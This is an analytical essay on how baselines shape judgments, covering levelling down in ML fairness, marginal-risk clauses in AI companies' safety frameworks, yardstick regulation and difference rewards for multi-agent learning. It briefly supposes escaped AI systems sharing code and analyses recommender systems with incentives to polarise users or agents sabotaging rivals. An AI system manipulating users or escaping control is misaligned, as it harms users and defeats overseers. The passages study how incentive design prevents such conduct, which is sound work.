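Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reducing a gap by making the better-off worse off without helping the worse-off. Derek Parfit used it in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, the world would be better in one way if everyone who can see went blind, because everyone would then be equally unable to see. Parfit found it hard to believe that this could be better in any way, because it would be better for nobody.

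He described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, rather than relative to others. On this view, change A has nothing in its favour. Change B is good for both groups, and the ten-point gain for the second group matters most.

Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several. In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin accepted that universal blindness would be better in one respect but denied that it would be better overall. He also questioned the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people think it is bad if the wicked live better than the good, even when changing this would benefit nobody.

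Temkin's reply can be put in numbers by scoring each option as its average accuracy minus w times the gap, where w is the weight given to equality:

| Weight on equality (w) | No change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 70 | 83 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 62 |

Taking one point of accuracy from the first group lowers the average by half a point and the gap by a full point. Levelling down is therefore never worthwhile if w is below 0.5 or, if the groups differ in size, below the better-served group's share of the patients. Change A beats change B only if w is above about 1.33, so someone can care a good deal about equality and still prefer change B. A developer who looks only at the gap acts as if w were infinite.

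The gap matters more when the groups compete. If a classifier ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs, an advantage for one group is a disadvantage for the other, and removing it helps the people who were losing out. Diagnoses are different because a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another. Levelling down can also be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public facilities, the city closed its swimming pools rather than open them to everyone. The closure gave Black and white residents equal access to public pools but hardly treated them as equals. The US Supreme Court allowed it in 1971.

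### Levelling down in machine learning

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell found that many methods for making classifiers fairer reach equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. Researchers usually define fairness as a small gap between groups, then try to preserve as much accuracy as possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result strict egalitarianism "by default", since few of these researchers argue for it. They concluded that the field does not measure or report what it would need to justify this levelling down, and proposed setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead.

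Experiments on image classifiers had already found the same pattern. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, including Russell, reported that existing fairness methods lowered performance for all groups, most of all for the groups with the best results. This is worse than change A, because the disadvantaged group loses too. One method they proposed improved results for the disadvantaged groups by generating additional training examples, so levelling down is not the only way to narrow a gap.

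The choice of measure can hide the damage from researchers. Gaurav Maheshwari and colleagues, in *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), studied groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as older women. They found that apparent gains in fairness under earlier definitions came from worse results for the best-served group rather than better results for the worst-served. Their own measure combines relative and absolute performance.

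### Marginal risk and its baselines

AI companies face a similar choice of measure when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and a baseline. If the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 5% with a new model and 4% without it, the absolute risk is 5% and the marginal risk is one percentage point.

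A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose a new model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a toxic agent. The same test results would show that it is a great help compared with a search engine and the chatbots of 2023, but that it adds little compared with a rival's model that can do nearly the same.

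The workshop paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. A reader who learns that a model "does not significantly increase risk" may therefore not know whether the company means the risk is low or already high. Williams and colleagues list further baselines, including human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model.

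### Ten releases that each pass the test

Suppose companies release ten models, one after another. Attackers always use the most dangerous model available, so the total risk equals the risk from that model. The total risk starts at 2% a year. A company may release a model if it adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk, and each new model adds exactly that much.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the starting level |
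|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2nd | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 5th | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10th | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every release passes, yet the total risk rises from 2% to 12%. If the baseline had stayed at the starting level, the second release would have failed the same one-point test. A stricter limit on each step does not solve the problem, because under a half-point limit the companies could still reach 12% with twenty smaller releases.

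If each release can add at most t points, n releases can add nt points in total, so a limit on each release doesn't limit the total unless the number of releases is also limited. Each increase becomes part of the baseline as soon as it happens. The stepwise baseline for AI agents is similar, because it counts the vase as broken once the agent has opened the door.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, calls this "risk creep". In a 2025 report on how its members set their limits, it acknowledged that many small increases in risk could add up to a large one, even if none crosses a threshold on its own.

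### Competitor clauses in company policies

Williams and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of thirteen organisations in October 2025 and found at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies have since revised several of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. It covers the case where another developer releases a highly dangerous system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. As Williams and colleagues quote the clause, OpenAI must also meet four conditions:

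- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".
- It shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

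Anthropic has moved further from its original approach. Until 2026 its policy set out the safeguards that more capable models would need, but let it relax them if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively little risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may rely on this argument when it finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report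 must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

The other four companies compare more briefly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, which shows how many of the clauses in the GovAI brief come from documents that companies have replaced:

| Company | Version quoted by GovAI | Comparison with other models or tools | Newer version by September 2026 |
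|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | April 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | A risk is critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model" | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers "the marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including models that anyone can download | February 2026 |
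| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for material "uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search | None |

Amazon's wording might or might not include rivals' models. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would meet Meta's 2025 definition, because the attack could still happen using the other one. Yet the attack would be impossible if neither model had been released.

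### Reasons to use marginal risk

Marginal risk measures only the risk that a release adds. If terrorists can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, keeping a second, equally capable model off the market may protect nobody. The difference reward for firefighting agents worked the same way, giving an agent no credit for treating ground that a teammate had already treated. Measuring marginal risk also stops a company from blaming a model for information that anyone can find in a library.

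Absolute risk is also harder to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Evaluators can more easily test whether people complete a dangerous task better with a model than without it. The GovAI brief accepts marginal risk as a sensible measure in general but criticises using competitors as the baseline.

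Anthropic also argues strategically that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on the predictions that a pause would not persuade others to slow down and that Anthropic would do more good by staying at the front than harm by continuing to compete. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

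Other industries compare risks too. European transport regulators use a principle known by the French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Because this rule compares new systems with the best existing ones, it can only maintain or raise the standard, whereas a competitor clause lets an AI company compare itself with the worst and relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

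### When another risky model adds risk

A company that lowers its safeguards close to a rival's level leaves the total risk unchanged only if the two models are substitutes. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for this in the case of misuse: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because different models can have complementary strengths.

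A small example shows why switching matters. Suppose four companies' models each receive 100 dangerous requests a year. Three of the models refuse 99 and the fourth refuses 50, so 53 of the 400 requests succeed. The three careful companies then cut their safeguards until each of their models refuses only 60.

| | Successful requests before | Successful requests after |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stay with the model they know | 53 | 170 |
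| All attackers use the weakest model | 200 | 200 |

If every attacker already uses the weakest model, the careful companies' safeguards have no effect, and removing some of them does no harm. If attackers instead keep using the models they use now, removing those safeguards more than triples the number of successful requests. The three companies remain more protective than the fourth in both cases, so OpenAI's condition about staying more protective than the other developer would not prevent the increase. Its condition about overall risk would prevent it, but only if OpenAI knew how attackers behave.

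Unlike harm from misuse, accidental harm can add up across models because it does not depend on an attacker choosing one. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a second chatbot with the same fault and an equal number of new users doubles the number of people harmed. The number stays the same only if the second chatbot's users would otherwise have used the first.

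Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, may also add up. Suppose each model has an independent chance r of causing such a disaster. The chance that at least one of n models does so is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 1%, ten models create a total risk of 9.6%, and the tenth adds 0.91 points, nearly as much as it would add if it were the only one. The other nine are barely an excuse. With r at 50%, the figures look very different:

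| Model | Risk it adds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 points | 50% |
| 2nd | 25 points | 75% |
| 3rd | 12.5 points | 87.5% |
| 4th | 6.3 points | 93.8% |
| 5th | 3.1 points | 96.9% |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than five points would forbid the first four models and permit the fifth, whose marginal risk is smallest because disaster is already almost certain. Real models share methods and may share flaws, so their risks are probably not independent, which would make each additional model's contribution smaller. But Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped systems might exchange code or strategies, which would make each contribution larger.

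### Errors about rivals

Even where the models are substitutes, a company has to know what its rival has built. According to Williams and colleagues, it must establish that the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that the model's safeguards are weaker than the company's, and that relaxing the company's safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The first step is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. An outsider has less evidence, and a rival's publicity may exaggerate what its model can do. The second step is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret, and outside testing may not reveal them. Overrating a rival's model or underrating its safeguards makes the baseline look more dangerous,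 so the company's own contribution looks smaller.

Competition gives a company a reason to make those mistakes. A high estimate of the baseline is enough, without any change to the real one, as with the forest developers who earned credits from high forecasts of deforestation. Safety evaluators have no fixed past level to check the estimate against, and the frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed did not explain how companies would carry out the three steps.

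### How companies shape their own baseline

Critics also object that companies partly create the baseline themselves. A company's earlier models become part of what is "already available", and each release may push rivals to release their own. Two developers could each relax their safeguards because they expect the other to do so, even though both would have kept them under an agreement. Each developer's analysis would look sound on its own terms, because each treats the other's conduct as fixed.

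Williams and colleagues write that when competitors define the baseline, the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for the industry. They say standards could fall suddenly, as several companies respond to one that lowers its own, or gradually, through steps too small to attract attention.

Models that anyone can download make the baseline harder to lower. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. After a dangerous model is released, a post-AI baseline permanently includes it, and the risk from it falls only if defences improve.

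Courts do not always accept a marginal defence. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without that mine, so the individual contributions add up to zero even though the mines caused his cancer. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all the owners liable. A company that recognises a danger and later weakens its protections because of a competitor may also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

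Some evidence suggests that standards are already falling. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Language models did much of the work of classifying the changes, and no other person checked it independently. The study did not test whether competitor clauses caused the changes. However, Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

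In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also warned that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken standards collectively. They scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They judged written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

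### Fixed baselines

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic does this for one of its capability thresholds, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that, in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023, would require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A rival's release in 2026 therefore cannot make Anthropic's model look less capable on this test.

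A company can change the baseline it uses. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold by whether AI had substantially accelerated AI development, for example by doubling its pace, compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. Zhu records that the company's September 2025 revision replaced these dates with "historical rates" and dropped the doubling example. If the period used for "historical rates" moves forward each year, the baseline will gradually come to include a steady acceleration.

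A fixed date also leaves open which comparison to make. Suppose AI development advanced by 10 units a year in the past and still does, but would now advance by only 4 without AI tools. The pace is then the same as in the past, but 2.5 times what it would be without the tools. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that a case like this would not cross its threshold for automated research, because it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration. The historical comparison suits that purpose, but it would not show how much the company had come to depend on AI to do its research.

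The Frontier Model Forum objects that a permanent historical baseline could hold back careful developers while others ignore it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A new vaccine could make a biological attack less dangerous, and a new laboratory technique could make one easier. A fixed baseline can allow for such changes if evaluators update everything except the AI models. But the more time passes after 2023, the more they will have to guess what the world would be like without later AI.

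### Absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold limits the total instead of the increase. Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. They recommend stricter triggers for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor them or restore safeguards that users remove. In the example of the ten releases, a 5% limit on total risk would have stopped them after the third.

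It is hard to choose a limit for total risk and to know when the total has reached it. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. An explicit limit would at least let outsiders see when a company had relaxed it. But a company that respects its limit cannot keep total risk below it if competitors keep adding risk.

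A company can also report the absolute level of risk without basing its decision on it. Anthropic has committed to estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to saying when it considers a model's risk significant "in absolute terms", even if the company's own contribution is relatively small. This prevents the comparison from hiding the danger, although the company may still go ahead.

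### Conditions on competitor clauses

Other proposals, including OpenAI's four conditions and Anthropic's requirement for board and trust approval, allow comparisons with rivals but restrict their use. Public acknowledgement makes it harder for a company to relax its safeguards quietly. Approval by the trust brings in people outside the management team, but the board and trustees may depend on the company's own account of its rivals.

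The default level of safeguards matters when a company knows little about its competitors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for GovAI, that Anthropic used to start with strong planned safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic might adopt the same safeguards under either policy if it knew exactly what its rivals were doing. If it knows little, it will keep the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy would have had it keep the strong ones. Anthropic does commit to maintaining its present protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do.

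Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused under the old one, and thought that keeping both the promise and the escape clause would have tempted it to describe the added risk as small even when it was not. They preferred an open statement of what the company would do and regular risk reports. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

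Comparison can also raise standards. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its most advanced competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. This commitment is weakest when a rival is careless or secretive, because Anthropic then lacks the evidence that would trigger it.

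Companies could meet all of these conditions without anyone knowing how much risk they are creating together. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk. Such a body would need information from every major developer, including safeguard details that companies now keep from one another.

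## Rules for preventing these failures

Regulators of water and electricity monopolies similarly lack information, because each monopoly knows its own costs better than they do. Economists proposed a rule that uses other firms' results as the baseline.

### Setting a firm's price from other firms' costs

If a regulator lets a water company charge whatever covers its costs, the company gains nothing by cutting them. If the regulator fixes a price instead, the company keeps what it saves, but the regulator has to guess what an efficient company would need. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed making the price depend on what identical firms spend. In its simplest form,

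highest price for firm 1 = average cost of the other firms

A firm's price does not depend on its own cost, so the rule meets the independence condition and the firm keeps everything it saves. In Shleifer's model, each firm then cuts its costs by the socially efficient amount. The method extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) lists British water companies, Dutch and Spanish energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses among the industries where regulators have used it. In several cases efficiency improved or prices fell, but other cases were less successful.

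The rule stops a firm from earning a higher price by letting its own costs rise. A firm can still gain when other firms' costs rise, so the rule works best when the monopolies are too far apart to harm one another. Its best-known weakness is that the firms can agree to keep all their costs high. Shleifer warned of this "susceptibility to collusive manipulation".

Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested this with pairs of students who ran two local monopolies for 50 rounds. A firm earned its profit plus a "benefit of slack", which stood for the easier life of managers who do not hold costs down. One version capped each firm's price at the other's cost. The other capped both prices at the average of the two costs, so a firm that let its own cost rise by 1 also raised its own price by 0.5. The theoretical payoffs for each firm were:

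| Price cap | Cost without collusion | Payoff without collusion | Payoff if both set a cost of 20 | Payoff from breaking that agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other firm's cost | 4 | 144 | 400 | 544 |
| Average of both costs | 13.1 | 353 | 400 | 441 |

A cost of 4 is best for society, so the first version works perfectly if the firms act separately. But it leaves them so little that each gains 256 by colluding, compared with 47 under the average. In the experiment, nearly 60% of cost choices under the first version were the collusive level of 20, compared with about 25% under the second. The first version achieved 76% of the greatest possible welfare and the second 88%, the opposite of the order that theory predicts. Players seem to have reached high costs by copying each other. Under the first version, a player whose cost had been lower than their partner's raised it in the next round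 58% of the time and lowered it 9% of the time.

Dijkstra and colleagues got a different result when they let players chat and varied the number and size of the firms. In a market with one firm twice as large as the other, where full collusion meant a price of 12, they compared four caps:

| Price cap | Predicted price without collusion | Average price | Rounds in which both chose a cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
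| Other firm's cost | 1.0 | 9.8 | 56% |
| Average weighted by size | 6.7 | 10.8 | 43% |
| Unweighted average | 6.0 | 11.0 | 71% |
| Lowest cost in the industry | 12.0 | 11.7 | 92% |

The last cap did worst, although it sounds the strictest. A firm that cuts its cost below everyone else's lowers its own price by the same amount, so firms don't need an agreement to keep costs high. Across five kinds of market, the cap that left out a firm's own cost produced slightly lower prices than the weighted average (9.71 against 10.32), but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

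A different version therefore did better in each experiment. In both, collusion undid most of what the stricter rule should have achieved. Both used only two or three firms, and a larger group would probably find it harder to keep an agreement.

A second-price auction uses the same principle. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to a bidder and the next bid is $80, she pays $80 whether she bids $90 or $100, and loses the painting if she bids $70. She therefore has no reason to bid more or less than the painting is worth to her. The seller may receive less than the winner was willing to pay. As in yardstick competition, each person's figure sets what someone else pays, so two bidders can agree that one of them will bid nothing, and a spiteful loser can bid $99 to make the winner pay $19 more.

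### Separating opponents from rivals

Researchers who study cooperation between computer programs often run tournaments in which every program plays every other, then rank the programs by total score. Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains how this ranking can reward programs for harming their opponents. Suppose a program can sometimes secretly remove 100 points from its opponent's score, without gaining or losing any itself. The opponent could then fall below it in the ranking, so it might even be worth giving up a few of its own points to do this.

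Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups, A and B, for instance at random. Each program in A plays every program in B and nobody else. The organiser then ranks the programs in A only against each other, and does the same for B. For a program i in group A,

score of i = sum, over every j in B, of what i earns against j

If i makes an opponent j lose 100 points, this affects only the ranking of group B. No score in group A changes, so i's rank stays the same. If the attack also lowers i's own score, i's rank can fall but not rise. This assumes that each match starts afresh. If i could weaken j permanently, the other programs in A would face a weaker opponent, and their scores would change too.

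Splitting the entrants into two groups makes the ranking less precise. With 40 entrants, each program plays the 20 programs in the other group instead of 39 opponents (Oesterheld's post gives 19). The random error in a program's average score is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of opponents, so the error is about 40% larger (√(39/20) ≈ 1.4). The organiser would need 78 entrants to give each program 39 opponents.

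Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on the game. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in the simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments that people have mostly run, because those games offer a program few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to itself. More complex games may offer many. Spite also matters less when many programs take part, as in other contests. But if only two programs have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, each gains from the other's losses, however many others take part.

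Outsiders can bring the problem back. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can run the ordinary tournament and announce a single winner. Even if the organiser publishes only the scores, a journalist can name the highest scorer across both groups. That comparison is unfair in a small tournament, where the two groups face different opponents, but it becomes fairer as the number of entrants grows. Once entrants care about the merged ranking, a program in A and its opponent in B are rivals again, and the program benefits from taking 100 points from its opponent.

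The organiser could hide the difference between the groups by publishing each score relative to the best in its group. However, if both groups contain nearly the same program, such as one that always defects, a reader could use it to work out the original scores. Publishing only ranks gives better protection, but readers then cannot tell a close second from a distant one. Publishing only ranks may also encourage gambling, since a close second earns less credit. Even with full secrecy, the rule leaves entrants with an incentive to take risks to come first, and entrants with friends in the other group could arrange for them to lose on purpose.

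Academic conferences have a similar problem when researchers with competing papers review each other's work. A reviewer can improve her own paper's position by giving a rival's paper a low mark, so organisers can assign each reviewer only papers that do not compete with her own. This loses less information than splitting a tournament, because a reviewer can read only a few papers anyway. But removing the material incentive may not remove all the bias. In the envelope-stuffing experiment, students marked their peers down even when their marks had no effect on pay.

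### Scoring against what would have happened

The company with two shops cannot easily separate its manager from her rival, because their shops are on the same street. It can instead subtract what the other shop would have sold if she had done nothing. Luring away the other shop's assistant would not change that figure.

Designers of a system that recommends posts want it to choose posts that suit a user's interests, but not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks become easier to predict. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such problems as diagrams of what affects what. They say the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over the user's opinions if it can influence its score by changing them. They prove that the diagram alone shows whether such an incentive is possible.

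*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), an earlier paper on the same theory, proposes removing the incentive to change a user's opinions by scoring the system on the clicks it would have received if those opinions had stayed the same. Suppose a user clicks on a moderate post 50% of the time and on a polarising one 40% of the time, but seeing one polarising post raises the chance of clicking on the next to 90%. Two moderate posts earn 1.0 expected clicks and two polarising ones earn 1.3, so a system that maximises clicks will polarise the user. With the original opinions held fixed, the two polarising posts score 0.8, so the system chooses the moderate ones.

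The system no longer has an incentive to change the user's opinions, but it can still change them. If every available post is polarising, the user will become more extreme whatever the scoring rule. The system may also benefit from polarising users through an effect that the designers forgot to hold fixed. For example, polarising posts might make people spend more time on the site and so click more. The original opinions are also hard to estimate, because most click records come from people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. Designers could use only each person's response to the first post they see, but that would leave much less data.

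The shop manager can also benefit in a way that the calculation overlooks. If customers leave the other shop because its best assistant has gone, some may come to hers. Those extra sales still count in her favour even when the calculation holds the other shop's sales fixed.

The difference reward, which credits an agent with what its team gained from its actions, deals with this better because it counts the harm. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes it as

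D_i = G(z) − G(z_−i)

where G is the result for the whole system, z is what all the agents do, and z_−i is the same without agent i. For the shops, G is total sales. If the manager does nothing, her shop sells 100 units and the other sells 80:

| What the manager does | Sales of the two shops | Her sales minus the other shop's | Her sales minus 80 | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 and 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
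| Sells 10 more | 110 and 80 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Costs the other shop 10 sales | 100 and 70 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Costs it 10 sales and gains 4 of them | 104 and 70 | 34 | 24 | −6 |

The plain comparison rewards every kind of harm. The fixed counterfactual ignores harm to the other shop but still rewards her for the four customers she takes. Only the difference reward makes both kinds of harm unprofitable.

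The subtraction also removes some of the noise that other agents' actions add to an agent's reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early version that subtracts a "clamped" term to reduce this noise. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* proves that the subtraction, like other baselines that ignore the agent's own action, does not change the average direction of learning. Under technical conditions, the agents therefore settle on a joint strategy that no small change would improve. In simulations, the paper's method significantly outperformed others, particularly with more agents.

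The missing result is still hard to estimate, as it was for the firefighting agents. But *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* avoids having to define "doing nothing" by comparing the result of the agent's action with the average result of the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one.

A company that paid its staff their difference rewards could run out of money, because those rewards don't always add up to what the team earns. Suppose a job earns $10 and needs two workers. If either is missing, it earns nothing, so each has a difference reward of $10 and the company owes $20. If either worker could have done the job alone, both rewards are zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which three agents' credits add up to 15 instead of matching the team's result.

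The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a worker's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. It gives each worker $5 in both cases. But for a team of n, it requires 2^(n−1) comparisons per worker instead of one. A team of 20 would need 524,288 per worker, so researchers estimate the value from a sample.

### Absolute scores and weights on others' payoffs

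The most direct remedy is to reward each agent for its own results, not for how they compare with other agents' results. Macé and colleagues recommend this for AI agents that train together. Absolute scores are not enough if a developer trains ten agents in one environment and keeps only the one with the most points, because an agent can still win by taking points from the others. The developer has to keep every agent that passes a fixed mark, or let each one earn its score where the others cannot affect it. For AI-written programs, the hardware's limit serves as a fixed mark.

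Rewarding absolute performance stops agents from sabotaging one another to gain rank, and it leaves no baseline to manipulate. But it no longer cancels out luck that affects everyone, so a manager loses pay when a flood closes the street. Agents can also still harm one another for ordinary gain, for instance by taking food that both need.

Macé and colleagues also suggest that developers could replace zero-sum games in training with tasks that need the same skills, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses to them. Developers would still want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes.

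They also propose rewarding agents for benefiting others, to offset any part of the training that rewards spite. The arithmetic is simple if the relative term is a difference. Let π₁ be an agent's own payoff, π₂ its rival's, and b the strength of the relative term. Adding a weight w on the rival's payoff gives

π₁ − bπ₂ + wπ₂ = π₁ − (b − w)π₂

When w equals b, the rival's payoff disappears and the agent maximises its own. If w is smaller, some incentive to harm the rival remains. If it is larger, the agent will give something up to help its rival. In the two-firm market from earlier, with b equal to 1, the results are:

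| Weight on the rival's profit (w) | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 4,050 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 48 | 648 | 2,592 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 75 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

A weight of 2 makes each firm value its rival's profit as much as its own, and together they produce the same output as a cartel. Valuing a rival's profit can therefore hurt people whose interests the formula leaves out, in this case the buyers.

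With more rivals, the weight on each rival's score must match that rival's share of the comparison, which was 0.1 in the earlier groups of eleven. No constant weight works for a ratio or a rank, because the gain from harming a rival changes as the scores change. The rule for choosing which agents survive must also include the weight. If a developer trains agents to help each other but then keeps the one furthest ahead of the rest, selection still favours agents that harm their rivals.

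### Absolute floors

A designer who wants to keep the comparison can add a minimum absolute level, F, below which no lead counts:

score = V − B if V is at least F, and 0 otherwise

where V is the agent's own result and B is the baseline. Earlier, the manager had her largest lead when her shop sold 90 units and the other sold 50. With a floor of 100 on her own sales, that lead earns her nothing. A floor of this kind limits how far the absolute level can fall while the score rises.

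A floor on a manager's own sales does little to prevent sabotage. If she sells 100 units and pushes the other shop's sales down from 80 to 70, she still meets her floor. The company could rule this out by setting a floor of 180 on the two shops' combined sales. But she could then sell 110 units, reduce the other shop's sales to 70, and meet the floor exactly with a lead of 40. In a week when a flood closes the street, both shops may miss the floor through no fault of their own, and a manager who is sure to miss it has no reason to try.

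Some contests already have something close to a floor. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kong-Pin Chen in which a firm fills a senior post from outside if its own staff perform poorly. The outside candidate's output acts as a floor because no insider can lower it. Suppose two insiders produce 60 and 70 units, and the weaker one could beat her rival by cutting the rival's output to 55. If an outsider would produce 75, the weaker insider must also beat 75, which sabotage cannot help her do. If the outsider would produce only 50, sabotage works as well as it would without an outsider. The floor must therefore be close to what the contestants can achieve, and the firm must be willing to hire the outsider.

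The zero score for incorrect AI-written programs and the proposed minimum accuracy for every group are also floors. A limit on total AI risk is a ceiling that serves the same purpose.

### Detection, penalties and smaller prizes

When an organiser cannot avoid ranking people who can hurt each other, it can make sabotage cost more or winning matter less. In the earlier contest model, gW is what an extra unit of effort or sabotage is worth to a contestant, and k is the cost of sabotage relative to effort. Now add an expected penalty, p, for each unit of sabotage, equal to the chance of detection times the fine. Then

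effort = gW
sabotage = (gW − p) / k, or zero if p is larger than gW

The table starts from the case in which sabotage costs half as much as effort and each worker destroys more than the other makes:

| Policy | Effort | Sabotage | Net output of each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (gW = 1, k = 0.5) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Halve the prize | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Expected penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected penalty of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

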